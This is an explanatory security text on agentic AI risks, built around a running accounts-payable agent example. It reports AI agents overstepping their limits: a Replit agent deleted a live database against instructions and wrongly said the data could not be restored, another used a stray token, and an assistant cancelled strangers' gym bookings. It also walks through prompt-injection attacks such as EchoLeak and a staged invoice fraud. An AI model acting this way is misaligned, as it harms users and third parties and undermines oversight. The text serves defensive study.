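Prompt injection can cause tool abuse when the model treats text in a document such as a PDF invoice as an instruction. The model then calls a tool it has permission to use, which sends data outside the company or changes a record. The tool call is a good place to intervene because it contains exact details to check, such as the supplier, amount and account number, whereas a filter on incoming email can check only prose.

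The damage can also affect the agent's later work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent then observes that change and uses it in its next decisions. Once a fraudster's account number is in the supplier's record, the next fraudulent invoice matches the record and looks more trustworthy than a real one.

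Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

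Ordinary access control doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to change a supplier's record and nothing checks whose instructions it is following. The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows the same pattern, and the audit logs there look legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity. Limiting the agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text, the rule that David C passes on, would close this gap.

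Checking each call separately can also miss a harmful sequence. Suppose the accounts-payable agent finds an unpaid order, changes the supplier's bank details, pays $9,900, and then restores the old details. It has permission for all four steps, and the last one removes the evidence from the supplier's record. The hold on payments to recently changed accounts, which the STPA analysis suggested, would catch this because it takes the earlier change of bank details into account.

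The steps of an attack on an agent can look innocent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that replaces requests for human permission with automatic checks. Rehberger asked the agent to summarise a web page he controlled. The page returned an error, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a compressed folder. It unpacked the folder but refused to run the unknown program inside. It then wrote its own small script and ran it in that folder, and the script loaded a file that Rehberger had named after a standard component.

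The page used in Rehberger's attack contained no instructions to do harm, yet the attack succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. An outside firm hired by Anthropic had already run 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. The firm's scenarios evidently did not include an attack like Rehberger's, so the two results are compatible.

### Tools that other people wrote

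In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description or in the results the tool returns. A poisoned description can work even if the agent never calls that tool, because the model usually reads all the descriptions before choosing a tool.

A tool description can also mislead an agent without containing a command. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If the accounts-payable agent had two currency converters, and one was described as the most accurate and up to date, the agent might prefer it regardless of its actual quality.

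Sometimes a tool's own code is malicious. In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address. The model had made no mistake, since it had called an email tool to send an email. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical calculator plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges.

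Reviewers need to inspect a tool's description and its code separately. A scan for suspicious instructions would not have found the extra recipient in postmark-mcp's code, and a programmer reading the code might skip the description. Pinning tools to fixed versions and limiting their network access help against both malicious descriptions and malicious code. An accounts-payable agent's inbox reader, for example, needs to reach only the mail provider. Pinning delays security updates, because someone has to inspect those too.

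### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. EchoLeak let an outsider extract that data. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Security, the firm that discovered it, published the details in June 2025. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The text read like advice to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
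2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put internal data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the data in it, towards the attacker. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites on request.

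A threat model would have needed three trust boundaries here: where outside email enters the search index, where retrieved text enters the model's context, and where the model's answer enters the browser. If the browser loads images automatically, displaying an answer can send data out of the company, so the diagram needs an arrow from the browser to the internet. A team could easily leave out this third boundary because an answer on a screen looks like the end of the process.

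Microsoft had a control at each boundary: a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links, and the list of approved sites. It lacked a rule that applied across all three, such as a ban on outgoing requests from any answer that draws on both outside email and internal documents. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Threat modelling could have led to a simpler design in which Copilot's answers never load images from web addresses that the model wrote, though users would lose some pictures and previews. A stricter design would keep outside email out of the search, but then Copilot couldn't answer questions about what a client had written.

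### How often injection succeeds

Developers now publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government AI institutes in the UK and US. Gray Swan chose 1,804 public-competition attacks that had worked against several models and ran them in 37 scenarios where success meant serious harm, such as leaked data or an unintended payment. Attackers targeting Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

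Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the agent operated a computer through its screen. The attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1% in that setting and 0.0% when the agent called tools directly. This gives the accounts-payable team some reason to connect the agent to the bank's payment service instead of having it click through the bank's website.

Other tests give much higher figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* takes attacks based on real cases and hides them in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. The average across the test's original 21 models was 34.9%. PromptArmor is a security company that advertises how often its attacks succeed, so it benefits from high figures, while developers benefit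 from low ones.

Claude Opus 5's results depend heavily on the test. All rows but the last come from Anthropic's system card.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | The attacks | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Fixed set from public competitions | 0.4% | Not reported |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker, tuned on these scenarios | 0.18% | 0.18% |
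| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.09% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker, tuned on these scenarios | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger attacker, trained for longer | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Adapted from real attacks | 10.0% | Not reported |

The two coding rows use the same model and scenarios, so the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% comes from the change of attacker. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a highly permissive test because it practised on the same scenarios it was scored on, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up. That caveat is fair for a stranger emailing the accounts-payable inbox, but it is less reassuring for a widely sold agent, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

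OpenAI's figures raise the same difficulty. In its August test, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, whereas PromptArmor measured 33.3% for that model. Cross reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. A buyer can't tell whether 2.87% is a good forecast without knowing how PromptArmor's attacks would fare against GPT-6 Sol.

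Benchmark scores also become outdated. Opus 5's attack success rate after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in Anthropic's September card. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking filters on.

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like a cyber security risk, these filters can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and attacks succeeded only on those requests, not on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A review panel that approves an agent on one model's score should therefore ask which other models might answer in its place.

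### Why a low rate is not enough

Repeated attempts add up even at rates well below OpenAI's 3.77%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 400 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 98%

A fraudster who added just over one invoice a day to the accounts-payable agent's usual load would reach 400 attempts within a year.

The calculation wrongly assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 independent attempts should break more than 99% of scenarios, or practically all 40 in Anthropic's first coding test of Opus 5. The attacker broke 27, some of them repeatedly, and never broke the other 13. An older result shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time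 on a single attempt. Two hundred independent attempts at that rate would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%.

An average attack success rate of 1% could describe very different situations. Every company's agent might fail once in a hundred attacks, or one company in a hundred might have an agent that fails every time while the others never fail. If each successful attack costs $10,000, a company's expected loss from 400 attacks is $40,000 in both cases. In the second case, though, 99 companies lose nothing and one loses $4 million. A company can't tell from a published average how vulnerable its own agent is, so it has to test that agent.

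The assumption also leaves out what attackers learn. They can drop an approach that fails and refine one that nearly works, so later attempts may have better odds. They can also reuse a successful attack on other targets. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Companies that use the same model can therefore all become vulnerable in the same week.

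Repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack. But if an accounts-payable agent ignores a malicious invoice and moves on to the next without reporting it, nobody finds out and the fraudster can keep trying. The agent's software should report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that someone can block the sender.

### What the defences cost

Each of the main defences limits what the agent can usefully do.

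| Defence | What can still get through | Cost at the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that look for injected instructions | New wording, and false data with no instruction in it | Clerks must check genuine invoices that the filter wrongly stops |
| Allow lists of permitted destinations | Abuse of a destination on the list | New suppliers wait until someone adds them |
| Separating the model that reads from the software that acts | Wrong values in the permitted fields | Unusual invoices, such as those with credit notes, go to a clerk |
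| Never combining private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel | Harm that needs only two of the three | The agent can't write to suppliers about their orders |
| Tracking where each piece of data came from | Mistakes in the labels or rules | Someone has to write and maintain a rule for every tool |

Filters are the easiest to add because the agent's design stays the same. Anthropic's filters, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. They made no difference in computer use. A filter that wrongly stopped 2% of invoices would also give the clerks eight more to check every day.

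An allow list doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the payment tool can pay only accounts that someone has confirmed, a fraudster's email can't make it pay any other account, however the email is worded. The weak point, as EchoLeak shows, is that a permitted destination may pass data on to a forbidden one. A bank account is a simpler destination than a web service, so allow lists suit payments well.

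Separating reading from acting gives stronger protection, but the company has to decide in advance what information the reading component may pass on. The accounts-payable form, which has fields for supplier, order number and amount, would cover most invoices. It has no field for "we delivered only half and will send the rest in May", so an invoice with that note would go to a clerk. More varied work produces more of these exceptions, which makes the agent less useful to the company.

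Removing one element of Willison's "lethal trifecta" mainly protects against data leaks. The accounts-payable agent has to read both invoices and prices, so it would have to lose every outbound channel, including email to suppliers. Removing those channels would not stop a payment to a fraudster, because stealing money doesn't require private data.

Designs that track data are more flexible. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

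In accounts payable, the software would label an account number from an email as external, and the payment tool would reject it. But the amount comes from the same email, and if the tool rejected that too, the agent could never pay anything. The company therefore needs a rule that accepts an external amount once it matches the purchase order. Most of the effort goes into writing rules like this.

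There is little evidence that defences work. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released their materials, and found that few had tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. For the accounts-payable agent, a fixed rule about which accounts it can pay would probably give more protection than making the model ten times more resistant to attack, because the rule still applies after the model fails.

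### An invoice that asks for new bank details

A fraudster might send the accounts-payable agent an invoice that copies a real supplier's layout and quotes a real order number. A note below the total reads, "We have changed banks. Please use the account below for this and all future invoices." The text is visible and doesn't mention an AI. Genuine suppliers send the same message when they change banks, so neither a filter nor a careful clerk could recognise the fraud from the wording.

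Injection tests don't measure this risk well. They measure how often a model follows an instruction that conflicts with its task, but updating supplier records is part of this agent's task. The agent could score perfectly on every one of these tests and still save the new account number.

The agent would read the invoice, match it to the purchase order, edit the supplier's record and pay. Later payments meant for the real supplier would also go to the fraudster. If the supplier sends five invoices a week, averaging $6,000 each, the company would lose $30,000 a week without any payment exceeding the $10,000 limit. If the supplier waits a month before asking about the missing payments, the loss would be about $120,000.

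The company could prevent this by letting only a clerk change bank details, and by holding payments until the clerk has phoned the supplier on a number the company had before the invoice arrived. If three suppliers a week change banks and each call takes fifteen minutes, the calls take 45 minutes of a clerk's time a week. A supplier that really has changed banks might wait an extra day or two for its money.

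A fraudster could still get around the phone call, because the agent's record editor can also change contact details. The fraudster could first send a harmless-looking note with a new phone number, wait three weeks, and then send the invoice with the new bank account. The clerk would call the number on file and reach the fraudster. The company therefore has to protect phone numbers as carefully as bank details, and its tests should include both messages in that order.

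## Excessive agency

The accounts-payable agent can change a supplier's bank details, although it could pay almost every invoice without that power. This is excessive agency, because the agent can do more than its task requires. People gave the agent this power when they set it up, so a reviewer can find the problem before anything goes wrong.

### Three roots

OWASP also publishes a list of risks for applications built on language models, and excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the current definition, a vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. Its main causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026),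 these causes are the same as in the previous edition and the advice has hardly changed, so the examples in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* still apply.

Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also edit and delete them. A team may also try out a plugin, replace it with a better one, and leave the old one connected. A tool that can run any command is the extreme case.

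A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access to the systems behind it than it needs. For example, a tool that only reads from a database may log in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. A tool for opening one employee's files may use an account that can open everyone's.

Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact action without an independent check, such as deleting someone's documents without asking them.

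Reviewers therefore need to check functionality and permissions separately. One who read only the accounts-payable agent's tool list would miss that its purchase-order search runs on an account with editing rights.

Fixing one root cause can be enough to stop an attack. In OWASP's example, an assistant that should only summarise email can also send it, and a malicious message makes the assistant forward private data to an attacker. An email tool that can't send, a read-only login, or a requirement that a person press "send" would each have prevented the leak.

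The weak point in the definition is the phrase "than its task requires". All four of the agent's tools look necessary if the task is "run accounts payable", but the record editor is excessive if the task is "pay invoices that match an order, to the account already on file". The panel should agree on the wording of the task before anyone lists permissions, because otherwise whoever wants the agent can define the task so broadly that nothing counts as excessive.

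OWASP's new ranking draws on more evidence than earlier ones did. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave those a quarter of the weight and a practitioner vote the rest. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. That is decent evidence that the problem does real damage. But the records come from public databases of vulnerabilities and AI harms, so they can't show what share of agents have too much access, or how often that access causes their owners any loss.

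### How it differs from tool abuse and misaligned goals

Excessive agency is a condition that can last for years without causing harm, whereas tool abuse is an event. Either can exist without the other. Even if the company limited the accounts-payable agent to the tools it needs, a convincing forgery could still cause it to make a payment. An agent with a delete function it never needed might erase the wrong files because it misread a request, with no attacker involved.

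Such mistakes may deserve more attention than they get. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners voted misinformation, meaning false but credible output, near the bottom of the list, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. Someone may notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, but an agent with write access can turn the same error into a changed record.

An agent has misaligned goals if it pursues something other than what its owner wants, like the agent that switched off security updates to maximise uptime. But an agent that is trying to do what its owner wants can still have too much access. Better training or clearer instructions might correct a wrong goal, but if they don't, only restricting the agent's access limits the damage.

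### Hard cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also incorrectly reported that he could not restore the data.

All three root causes were present. Building an application requires changes to a test database, but this agent had both the commands and the permission to delete the live one. Its autonomy was also unchecked, because Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to read and no other software enforced it. Coralogix's *Excessive Agency in LLMs* similarly argues that if a customer-service agent's refund limit appears only in its instructions, the model can ignore it, so the refund service has to enforce the limit. Replit responded by automatically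 separating test databases from live ones, which works whether or not the model follows instructions.

Coralogix also mentions an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a live storage volume. A list of the permissions that the owners meant to grant would probably have left out that token. The risk depends on everything the agent can reach, including passwords that somebody left unsecured.

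The gym case, which Australian media reported in August 2026, is harder to classify. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant was OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6 according to Willison (2026). It found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and reported that Andrew was now third. When he told it to undo the change, it could not. Andrew works for an Australian AI company and the story rests largely on his account, so the details deserve some caution.

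A permission audit on Andrew's side would have found nothing wrong, because his account had no right to cancel a stranger's place and the gym's software failed to check. The agent had excessive functionality and autonomy. It could send the booking system any request, though it needed only to book and cancel for Andrew, and nobody had to approve a cancellation. Accounts also differ on what Andrew requested. In Sharma's version, he asked if the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked it to do so. An approval step would have settled which he meant.

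In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the incident as goal misalignment, because the agent achieved the task in a way its user had not explicitly approved. The incident can also be called excessive agency, which explains why a stranger lost their place once the agent's goal had led it to look for a way up the list.

An agent can have excessive agency even if it has only the permissions its task requires, because it may use them for someone who had no right to ask. The update agent in the agencies' guidance deletes firewall logs for an insider. Installing patches doesn't require deleting logs, so that agent plainly has excessive permissions. Suppose the company removes them, and the insider then asks for a patch that restarts the payroll servers on payday. The agent needs every permission it uses here, but those permissions far exceed the insider's own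 rights. OWASP recommends that tools act with the rights of whoever made the request, which would prevent this. For any agent that several people can instruct, the review should record who may ask for what, as well as what the agent can do.

### Measuring the excess

A team can start with two lists, one of the permissions that the agent holds and one of those it has used. It then marks the actions that nobody can undo. After a month of operation, the accounts-payable agent's lists might look like this:

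| Permission held | Uses in a month | Can someone undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search orders | About 8,000 | Nothing to undo | Keep, on a read-only account |
| Edit supplier contacts | 31 | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | Give to a clerk |
| Edit bank details | 13 | The record yes, payments already made rarely | Give to a clerk |
| Delete supplier records | 0 | Only from a backup | Remove |
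| Pay up to $10,000 | About 7,500 | Rarely | Keep, with further limits |

Unused permissions are the easiest to remove, but how often an agent uses a permission doesn't reliably show whether it needs it. The agent edited bank details 13 times, but it still shouldn't be able to. A permission it never used in March might be essential when the company closes its books in December. Usage counts are only a starting point for the review, and someone has to justify each permission that stays.

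The lists should also cover access that nobody meant to grant. The team can search the agent's files and servers for stray credentials, and use the agent's own account to attempt actions that should be blocked. A credential search might have found the token at PocketOS.

Next comes the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds before someone stops it. For payments it is a simple product:

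largest payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

The accounts-payable agent can pay $10,000 at a time. Its 400 invoices a day come to about 17 an hour around the clock, so suppose that the payment tool allows 20. If the company would notice and stop a run of bad payments after three hours, the blast radius is

$10,000 × 20 × 3 = $600,000

This is a worst case and says nothing about how likely it is. Its use is in comparing limits, as here:

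| Change to the agent | Calculation | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 × 20 × 3 | $600,000 |
| Someone stops it after 30 minutes | $10,000 × 20 × 0.5 | $100,000 |
| No more than $40,000 an hour in total | $40,000 × 3 | $120,000 |
| No more than $500 a payment | $500 × 20 × 3 | $30,000 |

The hourly cap seems worthwhile. If the average invoice is $1,200, the agent normally pays out about $20,000 an hour, so a cap at twice that amount would rarely delay payments, yet it removes four-fifths of the exposure. The $500 limit removes more of the exposure but sends every larger invoice back to a clerk.

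The three-hour figure is the least certain, because a company usually knows its payment limits but has to guess how quickly it would notice a problem. If it found out only when a supplier complained a month later, the formula would give $144 million, although the bank account would run out of money long before then. The team can measure this time by having the agent send a few harmless wrong payments to an account the company owns and timing the response.

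The formula also leaves out damage that continues after the agent stops. If the agent saved a fraudster's account number in a supplier's record, clerks who take over the payments by hand will send money there too. Data theft has no equivalent of a payment limit, so the team should count the records the agent can access, which here include every supplier's prices.

### Reducing it

Narrower tools address excessive functionality. In OWASP's example, an application needs to write a file, and a tool that only writes files can do far less harm than one that can run any command. The accounts-payable agent could have a tool that proposes a change to a supplier's record but cannot save it.

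Task-scoped permissions limit an agent's access to the systems behind its tools to what its task requires. An agent that recommends products only needs to read the product table, and the database should enforce that limit. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that "you've turned a breach into a log entry" if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of a whole database.

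Spending limits cap the loss from a bad action but don't prevent the action. OWASP lists limits on an agent's rate of action separately from preventive measures, as a way to reduce damage while someone investigates. The payment service or the bank must enforce the spending limit, because anyone who gets hold of the bank key can bypass a limit applied by the agent's own software.

Making this agent's actions reversible may be the cheapest control. Most invoices fall due weeks after they arrive, so the company could hold the agent's payments for 24 hours before the bank sends them. If staff notice a problem within three hours, as the calculation assumed, they can cancel the whole $600,000. The hold helps only if staff detect the problem before the bank sends the payments, so it would not stop a fraud discovered a month later.

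Staged autonomy requires deciding how much evidence justifies giving the agent more freedom. Suppose a clerk checks all 8,000 proposals from the agent's trial month, when it can't yet pay anyone, and finds none wrong. By a standard statistical rule, n independent cases without an error give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3 in 8,000, or 0.0375%. At 400 invoices a day, the agent could still make a wrong payment about every seven working days. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on the payment limit at the next stage.

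A month without incidents is even weaker evidence that the agent can resist fraud, because fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that can't pay anyone. The team therefore has to run its own attacks on the agent each time before giving it more freedom.

The evidence also applies only to the model that was tested. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, one of its models used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, against about 3% for its successor. The rate fell in this case, but it could rise with another upgrade or a switch of supplier. A company that changes the model should move the agent back a stage until it has repeated the tests.

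### Human approval and its limits

Human approval is the usual remedy for excessive autonomy, and it works best for rare, serious actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want it before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. They also say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker could manipulate it into treating every action as exempt. OWASP recommends building the approval into the tool or the system behind it, where the model can't skip it.

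Human approval becomes a problem when there are many requests. A clerk who spent one minute approving each of the 400 daily invoices would need six hours and forty minutes, roughly the work the agent was meant to take over. In practice the clerk would speed up. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) names two dangers of this arrangement: approval fatigue, where people tire of checking, and automation bias, where they trust the machine too readily. Microsoft's testers exploited approval fatigue by wearing people down with requests.

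Older research from other fields gives some idea of the size of the effect. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of hospital software's warnings about dangerous prescriptions. Many of those overrides were justified, which is part of the problem, because people learn to dismiss warnings when many are needless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

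Wolfe's participants did a different task from approving payments, and they could not look up an order as a clerk can. Still, fraudulent invoices are probably rarer than one in a hundred, so a company shouldn't assume that its clerks would catch much more than 70% of them. The same research suggests that clerks would catch a larger share of bad requests if they saw them more often. The company could therefore plant fake ones, as airports do with X-ray images of weapons. It would also learn what share its clerks catch.

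Asking clerks less often is even better. If they handle only invoices above $10,000 and the three changes of bank details each week, they have time to phone about each one. Ordinary software can check the rest against fixed rules.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. This saves clerks' time, but the agents need to differ from one another. Gray Swan found in retests that an attack that breaks one strong model often breaks others, so two copies of the same model would make a poor pair of approvers.

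### Should agents get only low-risk tasks?

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is stricter than any of these controls. They don't set out a formal argument for it, but their guidance supplies the premises:

1. Agents may behave in ways their owners do not expect, with or without an attacker.
2. Current tests cannot reliably show in advance when this will happen.
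3. The harm depends on what the agent has the power to do.
4. So until tests and standards improve, an organisation should limit the harm by limiting the tasks.

The Replit and gym cases support the premise about unexpected behaviour. The agencies say that test results can shift with small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That slightly overstates the problem, since tests do separate better models from worse ones, but a company can't predict from a good average score what its own agent will do on a given day. Few people would dispute that the harm an agent can do depends on the power it has.

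The step to the conclusion is weaker, because limiting an agent's tasks is only one way to limit its power. Paying invoices is risky if the agent can pay anyone, but much less risky if it can pay only confirmed accounts, up to an hourly cap and after a day's delay. "Low-risk" could describe the task before or after these controls are applied. On the first reading, the agent couldn't pay invoices at all. On the second, the advice comes close to saying that residual risk should be low, which most companies would already accept. The agencies' recommendations fit the second reading better. They ask for short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, and an agent limited to tasks that are low-risk without controls would have little use for either.

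Judging risk by whole task can also mislead. Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents into four tiers and put scheduling in the second lowest, where failures have limited consequences. Booking a gym class is scheduling, yet it ended with an irreversible action against a stranger. The same scheme puts managing financial accounts among the uses where harm is significant but recoverable, though money sent to a fraudster is often never recovered. Classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility makes more sense, and the agencies recommend this elsewhere in the guidance.

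A practical objection is that organisations have already gone further. According to the opening of the guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations may be wrong to use them there, but advice that only forbids such uses will not help the people running them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has itself since softened the point, advising organisations in July 2026 to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". In its August notice on the gym case, it repeated the stricter version for individuals.

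Others object that tight limits remove the benefit of using agents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes it both less capable and less secure. He expects companies to respond to warnings about agents by adding more and more approval steps, and would rather they invested in detecting failures quickly and learning from them.

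The criticism of piling up approval steps is right, given how people behave when they receive many requests. But learning from a failure helps only if the company can absorb the failure. A coding agent that breaks a test database can try again, while a company that sends $600,000 to a fraudster has lost a large sum. Faster detection does reduce the damage, so it complements limits on access but can't replace them.

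The agent's benefit should also be judged against the alternatives. The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value steps altogether. If most suppliers sent electronic invoices in a fixed format, an ordinary program could match and pay them, and the agent would be useful only for the rest.

A company can reasonably let the accounts-payable agent match invoices and pay confirmed accounts within the hourly cap, while clerks handle bank details and phone numbers. This works only if the payment service enforces the limits and staff notice problems before the 24-hour hold ends. A company that can't ensure both should follow the agencies' advice literally and have people make the payments.

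## Non-human identity

The bank can enforce a payment limit on the accounts-payable agent only if it can tell which requests come from the agent. It checks the key sent with each request. That key is a non-human identity, as is any account, token or certificate that software uses to authenticate to other systems.

The bank checks who is calling (authentication) and, separately, what that caller may do (authorisation). A thief with a copy of the agent's key passes authentication as the agent, and the bank then authorises any payment the agent is allowed to make. Tighter permissions would reduce the loss, but the bank still wouldn't know it was dealing with a thief.

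### Kinds of credential

Most software uses one of four kinds of credential, and the accounts-payable agent already has three of them. In the table, API stands for application programming interface, which one program uses to call another. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an account without the account's password.

| Credential | How it works | Main weakness | At the accounts-payable agent |
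|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | A login that belongs to software instead of a person | Several programs often share one | The account behind the order search and the record editor |
| API key | A secret string that the program sends with each request | It works for anyone with a copy, often for years | The key for the bank's payment service |
| OAuth token | A string that gives a program limited access, usually for a limited time | Most tokens work for anyone with a copy until they expire | The access token for the mailbox |
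| Workload certificate | A short-lived signed document for one running program, with a matching private key | The company needs extra software to issue and renew it | None yet |

An API key proves only that the caller has the key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point about bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. People often leave both keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that stays with its rightful holder. Each request then needs a fresh signature from that key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it, although one who controls the agent's computer still can.

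### What agents add

An ordinary invoicing program makes the same few calls every day, so an administrator can read its code and list the access it needs. An agent, however, chooses its calls while it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, poses as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find and use forgotten credentials, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

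Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that one agent may act for more than one person or organisation within a single task. Suppose the head of purchasing asks the accounts-payable agent for a supplier's negotiated prices, and a temporary clerk then asks it about the same supplier in the same session. The prices are still in the text the model reads, so they may appear in the clerk's answer even though the clerk isn't entitled to see them. The accounting system can't prevent this, because it released the prices to someone entitled to them.

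An agent can create sub-agents and give them part of its work. A sub-agent may exist for only thirty seconds, while an IT department might take two days to set up an account. Unless the company automates account setup, the sub-agent will probably use its parent's credentials and have all of its parent's access.

### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to correct a supplier's phone number, but a forged invoice misleads the agent into changing the supplier's bank account as well. What investigators can learn afterwards depends on how the agent logged in.

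The quickest design is to let the agent use Maria's login. She gives it her password or runs it on her own computer, where it works under her user account. The audit log then records the agent's change to the bank account as Maria's. She can deny making the change, and the company can't prove that she did. NIST reports that people commonly share both personal and company credentials with agents in this way. Anyone who steals the login gets everything Maria can reach, including her email. The design also defeats the approval step for payments above $10,000, because an agent with a clerk's login can approve its own requests. To cut the agent off, the company has to change Maria's password and end her sessions, which stops her work too.

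With a shared service account, several accounting programs use the same login. When one of them changes a record, the log records only the account name, so investigators know that a person probably didn't make the change, but they can't tell which program did. The account needs enough access for the most demanding program that uses it, and anyone who steals the login gets all of that access. Changing the password stops every program at once, so someone will want to delay it when the monthly accounts are due.

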